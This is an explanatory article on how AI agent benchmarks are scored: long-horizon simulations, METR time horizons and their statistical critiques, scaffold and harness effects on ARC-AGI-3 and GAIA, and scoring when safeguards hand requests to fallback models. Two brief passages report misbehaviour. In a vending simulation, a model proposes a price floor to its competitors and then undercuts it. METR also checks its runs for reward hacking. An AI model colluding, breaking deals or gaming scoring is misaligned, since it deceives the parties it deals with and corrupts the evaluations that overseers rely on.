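A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 for τ-bench and 30 for OSWorld's older tasks, according to a conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026). If a model got 99% of turns right, its chance of completing the year without a mistake would be about two in a billion. But a bad order only costs money, which the model can make up later, so its result depends heavily on whether it remembers its plans and learns from its losses.

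Another slide from the conference charts the models' balances over time. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and then GPT-5.5. The newer Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, although it does better on most coding tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version where models compete with each other, Opus 5 earned the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

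Chance plays a large part in these rankings. Language models write the suppliers' replies, so two runs of the same model can get different offers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) is designed to avoid this by using suppliers whose behaviour is reproducible. Five runs are also a small sample for a test in which one bad early deal can affect the rest of the year.

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professional work, with tasks from 55 fields and contributions from more than 250 industry experts (*Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). In one task, the model lays out a circuit board in design software. In another, it traces the cause of a failing payment system through logs and configuration files. Graders compare the results with hidden references. In June, models fully succeeded on less than 1% of the hardest tier's tasks on average.

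Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers the current 122 public tasks, of which Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9%. In newer results on Snorkel AI's site, GPT-6.2 Astra is first with 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 with 46.7%. The organisers replace some public tasks with private ones about every six months to limit the damage from leaks.

### Where the order changes

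The table shows the same three models on four tests, and no model family leads on all four. The Agents' Last Exam figures come from Snorkel AI, and the rest come from Anthropic's November launch table. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and the OSWorld row shows partial-credit scores on the tasks that work without internet access.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
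|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 43.4% | 42.6% | 45.9% |

Claude leads at operating a desktop, GPT at scientific computing and Gemini at business workflows. Some of these leads are too small to matter. On Agents' Last Exam, the three models completed 53, 52 and 56 of the 122 tasks, and each score has a 95% margin of almost 9 percentage points on either side. Gemini's 11-point lead on AutomationBench is more likely to reflect a real difference, and it suggests that coding scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for office work.

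### Cost, task numbers and partial credit

Long tests are expensive because the model produces text for hours and usually has to process much of what came before at each new step. Opus 5.5 cost Vals AI about $0.50 per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its full run on version 4.0 cost about $4,700, or $14 per attempt assuming five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, though the two runs used different scaffolds. A single MirrorCode task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. An expensive run can still produce a low score. Claude Sonnet 5's run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost $9,600, and the model scored 12.4%.

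The tasks also take a lot of work to create. More than 100 people contributed to or reviewed the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Benchmarks of this kind therefore stay small, which makes their scores less certain. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured this effect by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 finance tasks and then drawing smaller samples from the results. The model completed 42.6% of the full set. With samples of 50 tasks, the middle 90% of scores ranged from 36% to 48%. With 300 tasks, they ranged from 41% to 44.3%. Each sample had a balanced mix of task types, which narrows the range. For 50 unrelated tasks, the usual formula gives a 90% range of more than 11 points on each side of the score.

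Partial credit gets more information out of each expensive attempt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, argues that all-or-nothing scores become less informative as tasks get longer. If one agent fails a ten-part project after two parts and another fails after nine, they get the same score. The drawback of partial credit is that a project that is nine tenths finished may be worthless to the person who asked for it, like a circuit board that doesn't work because one connection is missing.

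Pass rates and partial-credit scores can differ widely. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and a partial-credit score of 77.4%. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra has a slightly lower pass rate than Opus 5.5 but a higher partial-credit score, 73.1% against 71.6%. In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI reports 59.3% on the first version of the test without naming the measure. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists 59.3% as the partial-credit score, next to a pass rate of 34.2%.

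## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can finish

Pass rates on different benchmarks have no common scale, and none of them shows how large a task a model can complete. Researchers also can't compare them with scores from 2021, because the tests used then have become too easy.

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. The New York Times later compared the chart to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, write in their critique *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development.

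### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. About four people attempt a typical task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes because a slow attempt raises it more. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

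According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff first try out scaffolds on a small development set and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on the full suite, about six times per task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them where necessary.

METR then fits a curve to the results:

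P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family.

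If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7, each doubling of the task's length divides its odds of success by e^0.7, or about two. The odds are even at two hours, two to one at one hour and four to one at 30 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

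This model's 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes. For any success rate p, the horizon is h × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/b). The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 76 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that success rate. Measuring one properly would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and a model can run for days without achieving anything. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

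The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last third.

A horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do an employee's daily work. The people METR times have never seen the task before, so they are like new hires or freelancers. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might finish in a fraction of the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that can score the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside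 their own companies give much shorter horizons.

### From 170 tasks to 228

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks, ranging from finding a fact to training a machine-learning model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to game. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

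METR tested 14 models again. For four of them, the horizons and 95% intervals in minutes were:

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance, and a small part to new software for running the tests.

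The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the first suite's figures for the oldest models in this comparison.

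### Reaching the limit of the suite

The larger suite was nearly saturated within a few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because the suite was so close to saturation.

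In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Fitting the curve well enough to locate a model's horizon requires many tasks on both sides of it, some that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. With a slope of 0.4, close to what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 60% of eight-hour tasks and 41% of 30-hour tasks. A model with a 55-hour horizon would solve 75% and 59%. The two models would differ by only 15 to 18 points on the longest tasks, of which the suite has 31. The 95% margin of error for a success rate near 50% on 31 tasks is about 18 points in each direction, so a suite of this size can barely distinguish a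 16-hour horizon from a 55-hour one.

METR also did not publish time horizons for some models released around this time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its chart was never a complete list of the strongest models.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the exhausted suite's results on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research and development. The update still measured difficulty by human time, but added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. The lengths of these very long tasks are estimates, which are the least certain part of the method, and the update relies heavily on them.

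Kinniment and colleagues conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Some of them are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR reported in 2025 that the length of task a model can finish doubles roughly every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth in a year. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth in a year.

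The testers' budget affects the result more as tasks get longer. METR limits the tokens and time for every run and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that runs out may fail a task it could have finished with a larger budget. This hardly matters for a ten-minute task, but when tasks take a person weeks, a horizon means little unless readers also know how much the testers were willing to spend.

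The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment and give no quick feedback. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, but its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. If no design was useful to METR's staff, clearing the bar must require less than a useful design, so the rating is modest.

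A likely reason for the gap is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can recognise success immediately, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Measuring a horizon requires a clear line between success and failure and a measured, or at least plausible, figure for how long the task takes a human, and work of this kind often has neither.

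### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for a model by the same amount each time the time a human needs to complete it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and allowed difficulty to vary with human time in any way, as long as longer tasks were not easier on average.

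The relationship is close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes three. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. In the flat range, a tiny change in performance can also change the horizon a lot. This may partly explain why GPT-4's horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed its tasks.

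Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the criticism changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for current models.

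Other evidence supports the general link between time and difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper that predicts human working times from models' results, found a linear relationship between the logarithm of human time and the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks, with an R² of 0.81, so one accounts for 81% of the variation in the other. But when METR applied its method to tests of video understanding, human time and AI success were only weakly related.

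Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of which models are better and by roughly how much, but expressing ability in minutes is its weakest part.

### Errors in the human times

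METR treats the human time for each task as exact. In an examination of the method's assumptions (METR, March 2026), Alexander Barry estimated the error in these times by comparing how long different people took on the same tasks. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks have no successful human attempt to average.

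Because of random error, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so a model that solves them gets a horizon that is too long. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

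Another error works in the opposite direction. METR's average leaves out people who gave up, who would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 29, took the failed attempts into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If this correction and Barry's 30% are both about right, they nearly cancel.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already causes most of the uncertainty. A systematic error would be more serious. If METR had hired people who were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could then have a true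 horizon anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

### Errors in the curve

Strong models occasionally fail a task that takes a person a minute or two, and these failures can also distort the fitted curve. The formula gives such failures a probability near zero, so accommodating them flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

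METR's software made the problem worse by mistakenly penalising steep curves until March 3, 2026. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Giving all models the same slope best predicted results on unseen task families, but METR did not do this at the time.

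A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop comes from five research tasks in which the model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 is good at these tasks, and it succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

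Critics disagree about whether the 80% horizons are too long or too short. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty and the hard ones reduce the horizon more than the easy ones extend it. Barry's alternatives mostly lengthen the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length, and their curves for the strongest models stayed close to the simple ones, so Moss's estimate of the error is probably too large.

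METR puts little weight on these figures. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) in January that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". The formula has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa conceded that a more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR wanted a method people could easily understand.

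For the 50% horizons, Barry replies to the critics that most reasonable choices give results inside METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. That is true, but with intervals this wide, METR's data can't show which of two models is ahead when their horizons are 10 and 14 hours.

### Why the trend is sturdier

Most of these errors affect all models in a similar way. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be doubled, but a model with four times the horizon of its predecessor would still have four times the horizon, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including those that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian change individual horizons but don't dispute the exponential growth.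 Even Moss's tenfold error would only delay a forecast by about 14 months, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at 131 days each. Moss puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year.

Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend. Suppose the longest horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If METR's times are correct for short tasks but twice the true times for long ones, there were only five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. The error could also run the other way. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short and the true growth faster than it appears. METR's public data aren't enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

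The trend also depends on how the horizon is defined. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This definition gives a fairer comparison with humans, but the result is fragile. The horizon is the point where the model's and the humans' reliability curves cross, and both slope so gently that a small rise in one can move that point a long way. The people METR hired may also give up on long tasks for reasons unrelated to ability.

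It is less certain that the recent acceleration extends beyond tasks like METR's. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all of which focus on programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused recent training on problems in that form. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, too little to detect a moderate change of pace.

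All the reanalyses use tasks of 30 hours or less, while METR's November update also includes much longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between time and difficulty may be different for those longer tasks. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, horizons could grow from a week to a month with little real improvement. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if difficulty rises steeply with length.

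## Why one model gets different scores in different setups

METR's time horizons depend partly on how much work its staff put into testing each model. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR's staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two models and less on the others. Researchers call this work elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools and settings to draw out a model's abilities. METR treats its horizons as lower bounds because better elicitation might lengthen them.

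### Three scaffolds, five models

Starace, an independent researcher, published his predictions before testing five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, whose questions for general-purpose assistants require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was to attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting until it has an answer. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles, splitting the task into parts, carrying them out, and reviewing the work, which it can send back for revision. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

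The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 3 for Opus, the largest. On the harder questions, Opus had the widest gap of all five models, with 56% correct using ReAct and 84% using Planner-Actor-Rater. Opus already got about 83% of the easier questions right with ReAct, so a better scaffold could raise its score less.

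The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. ReAct had a different browsing tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Opus's scores with those two were too close to tell apart. A software fault also crashed many of the Claude runs, mostly with those two scaffolds. The table leaves out the crashed runs, which is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If they count as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points. Haiku's results are clearer evidence that structure matters. With the plan-first scaffold it answered only 22.6% of the easier questions, well below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to save money, so the gaps may be different in normal use.

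Coding tests show effects of a similar size. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Starace cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

If a better scaffold helped every model equally, rankings would stay the same. Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable. Individual pairs of models can still change places. With ReAct, Opus 4.7 scored about 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder GAIA questions, but with Planner-Actor-Rater it scored about 9 points above, although that lead disappears if the crashed runs count as failures.

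### What the model can remember

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July 2026, its developer suspected that the setup had lowered the score.

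OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

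OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old messages when the conversation gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in the official test. The two scores come from different setups and probably different sets of games. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official ranking, so the public games seem easier.

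ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, now tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" setup preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, lists GPT-6 Astra's best scores in September as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. In November, ARC Prize reported 70.3% and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (cited in Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

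The setup also changes which model ranks first. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, almost nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page ranks GPT-6.2 first, with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. These must be adapter scores, since they are far above both models' scores with the standard setup.

The same page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, with the standard setup, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, with the adapter. The gap is 92 points, but with the standard setup both times it is about 55 points.

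### Effort, time and money

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup and published what each run cost.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
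| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the standard setup and almost nothing with the adapter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort. A model that has to restart its analysis each turn apparently needs much more reasoning per turn.

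The most careful runs also cost the least, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer actions, and every action means processing the game's history again. More effort normally costs more and brings smaller and smaller gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

Even a small gain from a higher effort setting can decide which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' index only at its maximum effort. Mowshowitz reports that at xhigh, one step lower, it ties with its leading competitors at 62 points. The lead therefore matters little to a buyer who never uses the maximum setting.

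More attempts and larger budgets can also raise a score. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, they increased the number of conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved from two to five, at more than ten times the cost.

Scores alone don't show how long a model takes, which matters when somebody is waiting for the result. In OpenAI's simulations of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

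Starace combined score and cost by dividing total spending by the number of correct answers for every pairing of model and scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 per correct answer, partly because runs that crashed still cost money. The costs are estimates from logs and list prices, not billed amounts.

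A model's price per token is a poor guide to its cost per correct answer. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper than Opus's, but on the easier questions with ReAct, Sonnet cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus cost $0.24. Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

Cost per correct answer includes the money spent on wrong answers but not any harm they cause. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. They cost $2 and $3.33 per success, so the first is the better buy for someone who can recognise a failure and try again. Someone who can't would get five times as many wrong answers from the first model as from the second. Readers therefore need both the score and the cost, since a score alone doesn't show whether a model came first because it was better or because the tester spent more on it.

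### Prompts, hosts and machines

Rewording the prompt now makes little difference to scores on simple tests. Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, and found that each worded the prompt differently. The programs also had different default settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the scores differed by no more than chance could explain. Prompts had a larger effect on older models, and they can still matter a great deal when a model works as an agent.

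The interface between the scaffold and the model can matter more. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, which can carry reasoning from one step to the next. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the generic one that many testers use. The cause may be that the model lost its earlier reasoning, as OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3.

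Scores for models with downloadable weights also depend on the host, because many companies host them and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's results differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Others rejected requests when too many arrived at once, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss through a reseller of Amazon's service, the effort setting was lost along the way, so all three effort levels performed the same.

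These faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because people most want scores in the days after a release. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted an error as a wrong answer if it persisted after three retries. For its published scores, it normally repeats the run until no errors remain, so the differences between hosts in the experiment are larger than the errors in its leaderboard.

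An agent's score also depends on the machine it works on. A container with a strict memory limit may stop any program that exceeds it, so an agent that loads a large software library can fail where one that writes a few lines of its own code succeeds. The 6-point effect that Anthropic measured on an older version of Terminal-Bench came from differences in memory and processing power. Time limits can have a similar effect. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, eight tasks had limits so tight that they could lower a model's score by up to nine points, depending on which solutions it chose. An agent may also lose time waiting for a busy model server while the task's clock keeps running, according to METR's 2024 guidelines.

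Some tasks never run. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on those 477 could correspond to between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

### When a weaker model answers

If a safeguard on one of Anthropic's Fable models flags a request and a weaker Claude model answers it, the tester has to decide which model to credit for a correct answer. Testers of most other models don't face this choice.

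Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for several tests. One counts answers from the fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and the other treats every task that used a fallback model as a failure.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
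| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a weaker model helped with 23 of the 267 attempts, and 16 of those 23 succeeded. Counting those 16 as successes gives 227 successes in 267 attempts, or 85.0%. Counting them as failures gives 211, or 79.0%. Leaving out all 23 attempts gives 211 successes in 244, or 86.5%.

The three methods give very different scores on SRE Bench. Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, which gives a score of 42%. The other two methods give 22.9% and 10.7%. The 42% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the tasks that set off the safeguards may be harder or different in other ways.

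The effect was even greater for the earlier Fable 5 on science questions. It scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with fallback answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The difference would move it from second place to 94th. Readers can infer almost nothing about Fable 5's knowledge of science from the lower score, because the safeguards kept many questions from reaching the model. The higher score may be due in large part to Opus 4.8.

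Evaluators have treated fallback answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted Fable 5's fallback answers, which occurred on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and published one blended score. Agents' Last Exam reported results separately for tasks with and without a fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% on the same tasks, and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted.

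The blended score is most useful to customers who have switched on the fallback, because it measures the service they get. Customers without the fallback get refusals, so the score that counts refusals as failures suits them better. Researchers who want to know what the underlying model can do need results from Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, or at least results for the tasks the model handled without the fallback. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time, so all of these scores can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

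### One setup for all models, or the best for each

Evaluators can run every model in the same setup, or look for the setup in which each model does best.

A shared setup makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, and it keeps human ingenuity out of the result. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the 97.1% largely reflected the scaffold. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising one for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

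But whichever scaffold an evaluator picks as the standard will suit some model families better than others. A scaffold that discards earlier reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on it. In Starace's test, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly helped the Claude models on harder questions, but its benefit to Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

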